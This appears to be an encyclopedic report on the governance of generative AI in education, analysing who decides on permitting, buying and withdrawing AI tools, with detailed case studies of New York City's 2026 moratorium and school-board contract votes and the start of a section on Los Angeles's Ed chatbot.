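# Governance of generative AI in schools and universities: who decides, and with whose consent

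## Generative AI in education and the decisions it calls for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in reply to a request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which answers typed questions and instructions in ordinary prose. Students use chatbots to explain concepts, summarise articles or check finished exercises, and some have them do the work itself. Teachers use chatbots to draft lesson plans and comments on essays. Schools and universities have to decide which of these uses to allow, which products to pay for, and what to do about products that come into use without anyone at the institution having chosen them. The governance of generative AI in education consists of the rules and bodies that decide these matters and determine who must have a say and who is responsible for the result.

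School policies on generative AI have already reversed more than once. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned it that December, and New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, describes how those bans ended. By May 2023 the head of New York's schools was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. In 2025 whole education systems began to buy generative AI tools. That February, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students.

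In 2026 opinion shifted again, this time toward restriction. In June Norway's government announced a near ban on AI for pupils aged 6 to 13, according to Reuters' *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026). In September New York declared a moratorium (a temporary halt while an authority prepares rules) for pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles halted all student use of AI on its devices. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, traces the push in both cities to groups of parents, teachers and other residents. In November a British minister, Paul Waugh, said that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). These prominent cases are probably not typical, since Mills Rodrigo describes the vast majority of American districts as less restrictive than New York and Los Angeles.

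*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of full-time British undergraduates use generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024. Much of this use is fairly innocent. The most common purpose is to get a concept explained, while 12% have put generated text straight into an assignment. The survey polled 1,054 students in December 2025. A different organisation did the 2024 polling, so the rise between 2024 and 2025 is less certain than the rise since. The survey's sponsor, Kortext, sells study software that the questionnaire mentions by name.

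Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, put the figure at 70%. Pew Research Center (2026) had found 54% in autumn 2025. However, Pew asked about chatbots, while Common Sense Media counted any website or app that simulates human intelligence to solve problems, generate content or automate tasks. That definition is broad enough to include a writing assistant such as Grammarly, so the difference in wording probably explains some of the gap.

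### Four ways into a classroom

A learning tool is any software that people use for teaching, study or assessment, whether or not a school bought it for that purpose. Generative AI can become one in four ways.

An institution can license a general chatbot for everyone, as California State University did. One contract covers every subject, and the same tool can explain a chemistry problem or write a job application. The purchase therefore settles very little about how the chatbot is used, and individual academics and students have to work that out. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use a general chatbot and 14% use an AI tutor, according to Common Sense Media. These figures do not separate school licences from private accounts.

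A school can instead adopt a tutoring or curriculum product. Khanmigo, a tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, is meant to lead a student towards an answer with hints and questions. Like a textbook, such a product is made for a given subject and age group, and a school can hold it to the same standards. The choice between such a product and a general chatbot affects learning as well as contracts. Common Sense Media cites an experiment with high-school students in which a general chatbot harmed learning, while a version built to tutor did better.

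Companies also add generative AI to software that schools already use. Google's search engine now puts AI-generated summaries above its results, and 12% of American teenagers say that a search with such a summary is their usual first step when they are stuck. A school that chose its search engine ten years ago made no new decision when the summaries appeared. This route is also the hardest to block. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, judges it very difficult, and maybe impossible, to turn generative AI off across a whole district.

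Some tools are for staff only. Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body in England, helps teachers write lessons and quizzes. Pupils never log in to it, but they are taught the lessons it helps write. A ban on tools that students use directly would not cover tools like this.

Students also use their own AI accounts. A sixteen-year-old can open one at home without a contract or an administrator, and the school can decide only whether to allow its use for schoolwork. Blocking has limited reach. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device.

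Canadian universities' early use of ChatGPT was ad hoc and largely up to individual academics, according to an account that Pedersen (2024) quotes with approval in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*. She argues that educators had to adapt to a technology that was "to a certain extent, imposed on them". Her own analysis of 55 articles in a Canadian newspaper and *The Economist* documents the excitement in the press well, but it is only indirect evidence of what teachers went through.

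### Six decisions

"Adopting AI" in a school covers at least six separate acts, though people often speak of it as one. Permitting means allowing a use, whoever supplies the tool. Buying, which public bodies call procurement, means choosing a product and signing a contract for it. Switching on means activating the tool in students' or teachers' accounts. Requiring means making its use a condition of doing the work. Reviewing means checking, after some time, whether the tool does what the school wanted and at what cost. Withdrawing means ending the use by cancelling a contract, blocking a site or changing a rule.

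Alder Park is an invented secondary school, one of twelve in its district. The elected school board adopts a policy that permits generative AI from the age of 13. The district's procurement office then signs a three-year contract for a writing assistant that comments on drafts. In August an IT manager switches it on for every student, because the contract has started and nobody has told him to wait. The head of English likes the comments and requires students to run every essay through the assistant before a teacher reads it. The board's policy calls for an annual review but doesn't assign anyone to do it. In February a parent finds a passage from another child's essay in the comments on her son's. The superintendent, the district's chief executive, withdraws the tool that afternoon, two weeks before coursework is due.

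Suppose a student at Alder Park had objected in October to having her essays stored on a company's servers. Her teacher could not have excused her, because only the head of English could lift the rule. The head of English could not have deleted her account. The IT manager could have, but then she would have been unable to submit essays. The procurement office could have done nothing until the contract came up for renewal. Each could rightly have referred her to someone else. The missing review is a governance gap, meaning a check that no body holds or that the responsible body does not carry out. Because of it, the school learned of the fault from a parent.

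The same was true of the withdrawal in February, when a student who had come to rely on the comments and was halfway through their coursework had nobody to ask either.

These decisions also differ in how much choice they leave students. A student who is permitted to use a tool can ignore it. Switching the tool on for her changes what she sees each day, and requiring it takes the choice away. A school's written policy can therefore leave use optional while one department requires it, or require use while one department leaves it optional.

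AI rules in real schools are not much more orderly than at Alder Park. In the Common Sense Media survey, 28% of teenagers said that the rules vary a lot from teacher to teacher. Another 35% did not know or did not understand their school's rules, so any permission those rules give has limited effect. 23% said that their school bans AI, and 9% said that it does not seem to have any rules.

Reinert (2026), in *What we're learning about AI governance in higher education*, a piece from the consultancy EAB, recommends that universities make decisions at three levels: a statement for the whole university, rules on acceptable use from its academic and operational units, and expectations that each academic sets for a course. He reports that many universities do much less, adding only a line about unauthorised AI to the misconduct policy. Such a line covers only permission. Students seem to notice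 the vagueness. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 37% of undergraduates agree that their institution encourages them to use AI, and 36% disagree.

### Who can decide

Governments have begun to assign some of these decisions by law. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching across 27 American states in the 2026 session, 11 of which had become law by 10 June. Most of these laws leave many decisions to districts. Idaho's education department must write a framework for generative AI that covers areas including procurement and privacy, and districts must then adopt policies that fit it. Virginia takes a similar approach and provides state money for pilot projects. Maryland goes further on the neglected task of review. Each district must appoint an AI coordinator, and the state will support the evaluation and certification of tools.

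Oklahoma requires every district to adopt a written AI policy by the 2027–28 school year, but sets some rules itself. AI may not be the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement, and parents may opt their children out of student-facing AI tools without academic penalty. Under a West Virginia bill, the state board's model policy would automatically apply to districts that did not adopt their own.

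Guidance is weaker than law but more common. News From The States reports that more than half the states have issued it, and most bills that would restrict AI rely on age limits, parental opt-outs and oversight rather than full bans.

Countries divide these powers differently. Norway's national government, for example, makes some decisions that districts make in California. The table shows the usual pattern, with one example for each decision-maker.

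| Decider | What it can usually decide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry or state board | Permit or forbid across a whole system; set terms for buying and review | Norway's near ban for ages 6 to 13 (Reuters) |
| School board | Adopt the district's policy; approve large contracts | The written policies that Oklahoma demands (FutureEd) |
| Superintendent or university leadership | Buy, switch on, withdraw | California State University's licence for ChatGPT Edu |
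| Teacher or academic | Permit, require or forbid within a course | Course-level expectations (Reinert) |
| Software maker | Add, change or end a feature | AI summaries in a search engine |
| Parent | Refuse for one child, where law or policy allows | Oklahoma's opt-out (FutureEd) |
| Student | Use, decline where use is optional, or go round a block | The move to personal devices (Common Sense Media) |
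| Indigenous authority | Decide for the schools it runs; govern the use of its people's data and knowledge | A tribal council that runs its own schools |

Parents and students, near the bottom of the table, have a different kind of power from those above them. A board decides for thousands of people, while a parent decides for one child at most, and a student's most effective power in practice is to get round the rule. Among those affected by these decisions, only the Indigenous authority can decide for a whole community. The software maker answers to no school but can change what every pupil sees.

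### Being told, being consulted, being asked

For people who do not make the decision, it matters a great deal whether they are told, consulted or asked for consent. They are told when the decision-maker announces a decision already made. They are consulted when the decision-maker asks for their views beforehand but keeps the power to decide. They are asked for consent when the decision-maker needs their permission to go ahead, and they know what it covers and can refuse it freely.

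In August, Alder Park could have sent home a letter informing families that students would start using a writing assistant on Monday. It could instead have consulted them, by saying that the district was thinking of buying one and asking for their views by the end of the month. Or it could have sought consent, by enclosing a form and creating accounts only for children whose parents signed it. A fourth option, common in practice, is an opt-out, in which the district creates the accounts and lets parents write in to object. Whether a parent's silence then amounts to permission is disputed.

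Even a signed form would have covered less than it seems to, because consent applies to a particular decision, and a school that makes six decisions can easily ask about only one. A parent who agreed to an account in August had not agreed to the English department requiring its use in the autumn, or to any feature the company might add in the spring.

This scheme fits restrictions less well. A family can keep its own child off a tool, but it cannot keep the tool running after the district has cancelled the contract. It would also be strange to require a superintendent to get consent before shutting down software that leaks children's essays. So when an authority withdraws a tool from everyone, an individual student or parent can normally claim consultation at most, and in an emergency the consultation may have to come afterwards.

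## Legal authority and the purchase decision: New York City

Someone must have the power to decide before anyone can consult parents or ask for their consent. Formal authority is the right, under law or an institution's rules, to make decisions that bind other people. Influence is the ability to affect what whoever has that authority decides. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can do something about it, for example by dismissing the decision-maker or voting them out.

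Influence and authority often belong to different people. A parent who speaks at a school board meeting has influence, perhaps a lot, but the board can still vote against what she wants. A software company's sales team also has influence, and voters cannot remove it. A board member has authority over a contract until her term ends, even if nobody can punish her for using it badly. After a successful campaign, it is easy to mistake influence for authority because the campaigners got what they asked for. The difference matters if the person with authority reconsiders.

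New York City's school system has repeatedly changed its position on generative AI. It blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and later reversed the block. In March 2026 it published permissive draft rules, but in September it announced a moratorium instead of adopting them. Votes, drafts, letters and speeches document most of these steps, so this section can examine who had the power at each one.

### The mayor and the Panel

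New York's mayor controls the schools by hiring and dismissing the chancellor, who runs the system, and by appointing most of the school board, the Panel for Educational Policy, according to Chalkbeat's *Zohran Mamdani wants to end mayor control of NYC schools* (2025). The mayor appoints 13 of the Panel's 24 voting members, parent leaders choose five, and the five borough presidents appoint one each. The mayor picks the remaining member, the chair, from a list that state lawmakers draw up.

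That majority helps a mayor only if its members vote with him. Michael Bloomberg, who won control of the schools in 2002, dismissed two of his own appointees for opposing a plan on when pupils move up a grade, and the plan passed. In 2022, state lawmakers barred mayors from removing members for how they vote. Eric Adams, mayor until the end of 2025, then left three of his seats empty, which gave members chosen by others a majority.

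Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, had campaigned on ending mayoral control. Shortly before taking office he dropped that plan, and he persuaded lawmakers to extend mayoral control for two years, according to Chalkbeat's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani names 13 school board members* (2026). Panel members' terms run to the end of June, so Mamdani spent his first six months with a Panel that Adams and others had largely appointed. He named his own 13 members on 28 July 2026. While the city was writing its AI rules, he had chosen the chancellor but had not yet appointed his own Panel members.

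Under the state law *Powers and duties of the city board*, published by the New York State Senate, the Panel has no executive functions and mostly approves or rejects what the chancellor proposes. It must approve the chancellor's regulations, and also policies "directly related to educational achievement and student performance". For these the law requires 45 days' public notice and a published assessment of the comments, with reasons for rejecting any significant alternative. The Panel must also vote publicly on many contracts, but without the 45 days' notice.

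### What a contract vote catches and what it misses

Many general AI policies are vague about products, but a contract has to name a supplier, a price and a term. At the invented Alder Park, only the procurement office ever committed the district to a particular tool. Where the law sends such contracts to a board, its members have to approve or reject the tool in public before any money is spent. For many tools, this is the only time anyone makes that decision in public. It is also when the buyer has the most leverage, since the supplier doesn't yet have the sale. The Federation of American Scientists bases a policy proposal on this in *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), arguing that American states and the federal education department can deal with opaque, poorly tested tools through procurement and oversight powers they already have.

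New York's Panel votes on a contract if the department awarded it without competitive sealed bidding, if it is for technical, consultant or personal services, if it is worth more than $1 million, or if the supplier's contracts together exceed $1 million in a year. Approval takes 13 votes, a majority of all 24 seats rather than of the members present, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

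The Panel still cannot refuse many products, including free ones, which nobody has to buy. The department blocked ChatGPT and then welcomed it without making any purchase that the Panel could have refused.

Another gap opens when a company changes its products after the vote. The February 2025 agenda of the Panel for Educational Policy (2025) included a single three-year item for "the entire brand line" of one company's educational software. That wording seems broad enough to cover products the company had not yet made. Google's chatbot, Gemini, shows how quickly a familiar supplier's new product can reach staff and students. In spring 2026 the department added it to the staff portal and encouraged teachers to use it, without consulting parents or privacy experts, according to the campaigning blog NYC Public School Parents (2026). Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports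 that it could also appear when students searched on school laptops.

The law also exempts any contract that an individual school makes directly. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), principals can make smaller purchases directly from a supplier, but for larger ones they generally have to use a company that already has a citywide contract. New York has about 1,600 schools, so it is not surprising that officials admitted in September 2026 that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using.

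Schools can still use a product after the Panel rejects its contract. In October 2025 the Panel did not approve a contract for Amira, an AI reading tutor, for the third time according to *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (Haimson, 2025). Eleven months later, a spokesperson for Amira told Chalkbeat that 222 city schools were using it. Those schools probably bought it directly or used it under older agreements.

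### Refused contracts and a draft nobody liked

The October 2025 meeting was the first sign that the Panel might use its vote against AI. The Panel approved none of the three contracts before it, which were for Amira, Lumi (a company started by the former American football player Colin Kaepernick) and Kiddom (a platform that provides teachers with curriculum materials). Chalkbeat put the value of the technology contracts that the Panel voted down at more than $4 million. Adams's chancellor had been promoting AI in schools and had appeared at a conference with Kaepernick a week earlier.

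Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, had urged members to vote no until the department could show independent security audits and peer-reviewed evidence of better learning. Under the previous chancellor, the department had put her on a working group meant to write AI guidelines. She complained to the Panel that when the group asked which AI products schools were using, an official refused to hand over the list because of non-disclosure agreements with the suppliers.

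Kiddom's co-founder, Abbas Manjee, thought the Panel had misjudged his company. He said that its AI was for teachers, and that members did not seem familiar with the platform before grouping it with the others. The $1.5 million contract would have helped schools use reading and maths materials that the city required. His complaint is fair, because a member who dislikes one feature can only refuse the whole contract, and members are unpaid and meet monthly, so they have little time to learn what each feature does.

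On 24 March 2026 the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, published draft guidance with a traffic-light scheme for AI use and invited comments until 8 May. According to New York City Public Schools (2026), staff could use AI to brainstorm, schedule and draft routine messages, but not to grade, counsel students, monitor behaviour or write plans for disabled students. The draft contained much less about students. Mills Rodrigo reports that it put almost all their use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers.

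The department said that it had developed the draft in close partnership with the Panel's working group on data privacy, among others. Haimson, a member of both the privacy and the AI working groups, told the Panel a month later that the department had several times promised them a say in the guidance and that "we were denied that opportunity" (NYC Public School Parents, *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product*, 2026). In the department's announcement, however, Thomas Sheppard, another member of the privacy group, welcomed its partnership with parents. Both accounts may be accurate, since the department could have worked closely with a few members and shown the rest nothing until publication. Neither side has said which members saw a text, or when, so the claim of partnership is hard to check.

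The comment period drew calls for a moratorium. In April, over 250 education experts called on the mayor to impose a five-year moratorium, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Moratorium Coalition, a New York group of parents, teachers and students, wanted two years, partly because of privacy concerns. The Action Network petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* argued that most AI programs collect personal data for commercial purposes in breach of state law, and that Amira recorded children's voices without asking their parents.

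More than 100 people spoke for a moratorium at the Panel's seven-hour meeting on 29 April, Chalkbeat reported, even though the city had withdrawn its proposal for a new high school focused on AI earlier that week. The Panel then voted down a contract with Age of Learning, whose software teaches reading and maths to children up to second grade. Three representatives of the company, including its owner, had come to defend the contract. The department's description stated that "this contract contains no AI products", apart from an optional feature that used AI to generate recommendations from anonymised test results.

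Haimson and many others also spoke against the department's building plan that night, but by her account the Panel passed it easily. The AI high school proposal was withdrawn before it came to a vote. Haimson credits pressure from parents, which is plausible, although the prospect of losing in public may have mattered as much.

In late May Samuels gave way on the draft, saying at a public meeting that "we missed the mark" and calling AI the "most invasive technology that we've seen", according to Chalkbeat. Two weeks later 29 of the City Council's 51 members wrote to him and the mayor, calling the draft flawed and asking for an immediate pause in the use of generative AI in schools, as Bamberger reports in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*. They objected that the city had not engaged parents and teachers enough and had not dealt with student privacy, according to GovTech's *New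 York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The letter was not binding, since council members have no vote on the Panel, but it showed the new mayor that a majority of the city's elected legislators wanted a pause.

The city put off its final guidance. In July, Chancellor Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, Chalkbeat reported. The request was broader than anything the Panel had done, because it covered the small purchases that never come to a vote.

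### A refused contract with no AI in it

Mamdani's appointees took their seats at the end of July. A month later, the new Panel rejected a $1.65 million contract extension with the software company Oracle. The contract supported a help centre for more than 150,000 employees and an enrolment centre that takes about 1,000 calls a day. Officials said the contract included no AI tools and warned of disruption to "mission critical" systems. Chalkbeat attributed the rejection to scepticism about data privacy and AI spending.

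Nine members voted for the Oracle contract, six voted against and two abstained, leaving it four votes short of approval. Officials spent September explaining what would stop working without it. On 30 September the Panel approved the contract by 16 votes to four, with two of the mayor's appointees abstaining, as Zimmerman (2026) reports in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*.

A campaigner could say that members were right to make the department justify a data contract with a company they distrusted, and that a month's delay was worth it. An official could answer that a vote on AI had become a vote on anything with software in it, which put help with staff payroll and family bus queries at risk. The official's argument seems stronger on the August vote, at least if the contract contained no AI. The reversal suggests that enough members came to agree.

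### The policy of 2 September 2026

Eight days before the start of the school year, Mamdani and Samuels announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and would affect nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The table combines that announcement with New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

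| Group | Rule for 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| 2-K to grade 8 | No software that uses student-facing generative AI |
| Grades 9 to 12 | Approved pilots and supervised career programmes only; two compulsory 45-minute lessons on AI |
| All grades | No companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner |
| Students with disabilities and English learners | Assistive technology and other necessary tools stay available |
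| Teachers and other staff | May use approved tools for planning and routine tasks; may not use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions on placement, promotion or graduation |

The high-school pilots use Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. No more than 50,000 students in general education classes may take part, about 17% of high-school students by Chalkbeat's figure. A school may run pilots in at most five classes, and each student may join only one. Weekly use ranges from 15 minutes for Quill to a class period for Intel's programme, and a trained teacher always supervises. Children up to second grade get no individual devices in class, and the city recommends daily screen-time caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

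Mayor Mamdani argued that young children learn by struggling with problems alongside teachers and classmates. He also said he had seen no study showing benefits for elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. A lack of good evidence is a reason to go slowly, but it does not show harm. Mamdani said the city would spend the year studying the question.

Some objections to the moratorium came from people who wanted AI in classrooms. Richard Buery, who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity, told Chalkbeat that teachers were already using such tools to make lessons for parents to use at home and to give pupils faster feedback. He called the moratorium a blanket ban without exceptions, though it has exemptions for disabled students and English learners. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that other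 advocates of AI education said officials were depriving students of skills they would need after school. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, was more supportive. Its president praised the city for listening to all sides and asked for more than an hour a week of access in high schools later on.

Campaigners for a moratorium called the policy a step in the right direction, though they did not get the two-year duration, the ban on pilots or the tighter limits on staff that they had wanted. Samuels said that the guidance to teachers had not changed since March. Two lawmakers, Gonzalez and De La Rosa, asked him to postpone the pilots because the city had set no criteria for evaluating them, BK Reader reported. Their criticism seems right, since the department says on its page only that it is developing "a limited evaluation plan", and it is difficult to end a pilot on the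 evidence if nobody decided beforehand what would count as failure.

The policy also narrowed some gaps in procurement. Staff may not accept free software that would normally cost money, and any new request for software under $25,000 now goes through the department's technology, legal and contracts teams. The city promised to review every tool for its effect on learning as well as for safety, but the department acknowledges that its standard review currently checks only privacy and security. Nobody has explained how the department will detect features that companies add after approval.

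Enforcement depends largely on schools. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, worried that schools and individual teachers would have to work out after the fact whether what they used was allowed.

A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, is to assess the moratorium and the pilots. Its members will include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, campaigners, union representatives and experts. It is to deliver recommendations in April 2027 but will have no vote on what follows. In late November 2026 the department's page still said it "is forming" the coalition, which leaves members about five months to assess a full year's policy.

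Neither Mamdani nor Samuels mentioned a Panel vote when they announced the moratorium. A rule that removes software from two-thirds of the city's students is arguably a policy directly related to educational achievement, which by law would need the Panel's approval after 45 days' notice. The city appears to have treated the moratorium as guidance that the chancellor could issue himself. It seems the Panel never voted on the moratorium, the broadest restriction in the system's history, though it voted twice in five weeks on a help-centre contract.

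### The 38 products

At the press conference, Mamdani said the city would discontinue more than 38 programs that schools had been using or disable the AI in them. He did not name the programs. His education adviser, Ailish Brady, said the companies would switch off the AI in Amira and in products from the publisher HMH, and that schools would lose any product whose AI could not be switched off. HMH replied that its reading curriculum had no student-facing AI.

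Reporters spent more than a month asking for the full list. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that it included widely used reading and maths curriculums, assessment tools and a chatbot the department had built. Several companies said that their products did not contain the kind of AI the policy prohibits and that they did not know why the department had flagged them. The department answered that it was restricting student-facing generative features, not necessarily whole products, and was working with companies to see what they could disable. A handful had already disabled such features and had permission to continue.

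The companies have a reasonable case on procedure, because a supplier that learns it is on a list, but not why, cannot fix the problem or contest the finding. For seven weeks, parents could not check whether their child's reading program was affected. The department withheld the list of AI products in use from its own working group in 2025, and withheld the list of products it was restricting in 2026, so in both years no one else could judge whether its decisions were sound.

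The department's defenders can point out that the pressure got results. Education Week (2026) reports the argument that restrictions push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products, and a handful of companies did switch theirs off. On 2 December Microsoft announced safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, describes them in the context of nationwide efforts to ban the technology, though the timing alone can't show that those efforts led to the commitments.

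### Votes, parents or a new mayor

In *NYC's DOE AI Ban*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) wrote, "Parents forced this." Politicians at the press conference largely agreed. Rita Joseph, a council member, told parents that they had signed petitions and filled inboxes, and that government had listened. Elected officials like to credit their constituents, so the politicians' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

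The timing is better evidence, because Mamdani was already mayor and Samuels already chancellor when the permissive draft came out in March, and they announced the moratorium six months later. A change of mayor therefore cannot by itself explain the reversal. Opposition in New York did grow, with the April meeting, the council's letter, and a campaign that had been expanding quickly since autumn 2025. Opinion was also moving elsewhere, and Los Angeles announced its own halt on the same day, so some of the shift might have reached New York anyway.

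The new mayor probably still mattered, though this can't be tested. Under Adams, the same campaigners could defeat individual contracts but could not get the department to change course. Mamdani was suspicious of the technology industry and had promised to listen to families. He was open to persuasion, unlike Adams's administration, which was promoting AI.

The contract votes contributed to the moratorium indirectly. Every month, the department needed 13 votes from a Panel that the mayor did not control, which gave campaigners a regular public occasion on which officials could lose. Without it, officials could have ignored seven hours of speeches much more easily.

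That leverage has probably shrunk since July. On 28 October the Panel extended a contract with PowerSchool for a system that records teachers' absences. Hackers had stolen student data from another of the company's systems in 2024, including the records of thousands of New Yorkers. The department judged the company's past performance satisfactory. Haimson (2026) reports in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* that all five parent-elected members voted no and all 13 mayoral appointees voted yes. She opposed the contract, but her account of the vote is specific enough to check.

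The mayor and chancellor will next decide whether to extend the AI moratorium, amend it or let it lapse when the school year ends. The terms of the mayor's 13 appointees end at about the same time.

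## Decisions taken from the top: Los Angeles and South Korea

Campaigners in New York could at least count on a monthly meeting at which officials might lose a vote. Many decisions about generative AI in schools never go before such a meeting. A top-down decision is one that a central authority takes without first giving an effective say to the people who must live with it. A say is effective if it could have changed the outcome, even if it did not, so a hearing held after the matter is closed does not count.

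Whether a decision was taken from the top depends on who had a say in it, whatever the authority decided. A district acts from the top if it puts a chatbot on every student's laptop, or removes one, without asking anyone. This is easy to miss when you like the result. At the invented Alder Park, the parent who found the leaked essay was surely glad when the superintendent withdrew the writing assistant, but students halfway through their coursework had no say in it.

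A top-down decision can still be the right one, as that superintendent's probably was. Some decisions are also more top-down than others. Voters elect most American school boards, so parents have some say through their representatives when a board adopts a rule in public after hearing speakers, but almost none when an administrator adopts the same rule alone. Students cannot vote, so they do not have this indirect say.

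### The case for deciding centrally

The case for central decisions rests on the premises that a central body vets products better than schools can, gets better terms from suppliers, gives every student the same access, and reduces the use of unapproved tools.

Vetting a chatbot takes skills that most schools don't have. Someone has to read the security audit, find out where students' essays go, and test how the tool responds when a twelve-year-old types something strange. A district can hire a few people to do this once for all its schools. But a district may have the power to choose a tool without the staff to vet it, and then a bad choice affects every school. CalMatters' *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* attributes hasty purchases to thin staffing, enthusiasm for new technology and worry about being left behind. The people it interviewed thought it would help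 to bring in outside experts, ask basic questions and insist on answers in plain English.

A vetting team also cannot answer some questions. In a presentation prepared for September 2026, the Los Angeles district said it still had to work out at what age students should be introduced to AI and how to tell whether AI was improving teaching, according to ABC7's *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026). Teachers and parents have knowledge relevant to both questions.

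The bargaining premise is that a buyer acting for hundreds of thousands of students can demand terms that a single school could not. Utah's state board of education has adopted Google's Gemini for Education. Under the arrangement, Google does not train its models on the conversations, runs training sessions for teachers who want them, and offers AI courses and career certificates free until the end of 2027, according to Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*. But Google makes much the same promise about training data to any school that uses its education accounts, so it is unclear how much Utah's size improved the terms.

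A school district's size also gives it little bargaining power if it cannot switch suppliers. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement, Yu reports in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (2026).

Equal access is probably the most attractive of the four premises. When every school and family chooses for itself, the richer ones can pay for better tools, whereas a central licence gives everyone the same account. That does not ensure that all students learn equally well. Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) quotes an educator named Martin, who says that nearly all his students can already reach Gemini on their phones, and that what matters is who is learning to use it. A central ban makes access equal only inside the school building.

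Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, sees a good argument for switching off the most problematic student-facing features. But she prefers rules made by schools or communities to districtwide mandates, especially in districts as big as New York and Los Angeles, Klein reports.

The last premise is that students and teachers have less reason to use an unchecked tool once they have a decent approved one. This seems more likely to hold for teachers, who could lose their jobs, than for students. If the approved tool is the same Gemini that students have on their phones, it's unclear what unapproved use it would replace. Bans can instead push students onto personal devices, which is how many of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey got around a school block. Showing that a central policy reduces unapproved use would require measuring that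 use before and after the policy, which a one-off survey cannot do.

Even if all four premises hold, they support giving a central office jobs such as checking security and negotiating contracts, but not deciding whether an English department requires a tool. None of them is a reason not to ask people first. The usual reason for not asking is speed, which is a good reason when software is leaking essays but not when a purchase has been months in preparation.

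### Four governance gaps

Some institutions have made no decision about generative AI. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, found in 2023 that fewer than a tenth of the 450 or so schools and universities it surveyed had a policy or formal guidance on it. In a 2025 UNESCO survey of higher education, 19% of respondents said their institution had a formal AI policy and another 42% said guidance was on the way. The respondents came from UNESCO's own academic networks, so the share of all universities with a policy may well be lower. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 45% of American principals reported any school or district policy or guidance on AI.

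More institutions have probably written policies since. The California Department of Education published a model policy for schools in July 2026 (*Release of Model Policy*, 2026), after a state law had required a working group to develop one. But four governance gaps are common even where a written policy exists, and Los Angeles had a policy throughout the events below.

Nobody has a complete list of the tools in use. Software arrives through central contracts, principals' small purchases, teachers' free sign-ups and updates to products that schools already own, and no single office sees all of these. New York's officials have admitted this. In Los Angeles, the board's April 2026 resolution on screen time also called for a report on all classroom technology contracts for the board to review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen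 time limits*. The report would be an improvement, but it would miss any tool that came without a contract. If a district doesn't know a tool is in use, it can't fully ban it, and parents who don't know about it can't object.

The people affected also get no hearing. Rules on public comment usually apply to votes. In Los Angeles, up to ten people may speak for two minutes each on any item the school board will act on, with registration opening 24 hours beforehand, according to LAUSD's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026). When administrators make a change by adjusting a web filter, it never appears as such an item, so the public cannot register to speak on it.

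A hearing can be simple. ABC Unified, a much smaller California district, posted its draft AI guidelines online, invited comments, and now holds a quarterly community roundtable. *California Schools Struggle With How or Whether to Use AI Tools* (Márquez Rosales, 2026) reports that many people responded and still take part.

The third gap is that nobody is answerable when a supplier fails. One official recommended the product, a board approved it, a consultant helped to sell it and a company ran it, so each can blame another. If the company has gone bankrupt, the district has a legal claim against a business with no money, and students have no claim.

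Finally, a school or family may be unable to opt out of a decision, mostly because administrators create accounts for a whole year group or block a site for a whole district, and exceptions are extra work. Oklahoma's law lets parents opt out when a tool is adopted. When a tool is restricted, a school could, for instance, apply to keep using it if it uses it well. For either kind of exemption to be useful, someone must have the authority to grant it, and students who opt out need other work to do.

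### Ed

The Los Angeles school district introduced its own chatbot, Ed, on 20 March 2024. AllHere, a start-up in Boston, built it. The district called it a "learning acceleration platform", and the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promoted it heavily. The project was worth $6 million, according to Education Week (2026). *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* (Ding and Watson, 2026) reports that the district had paid about $3 million of that.

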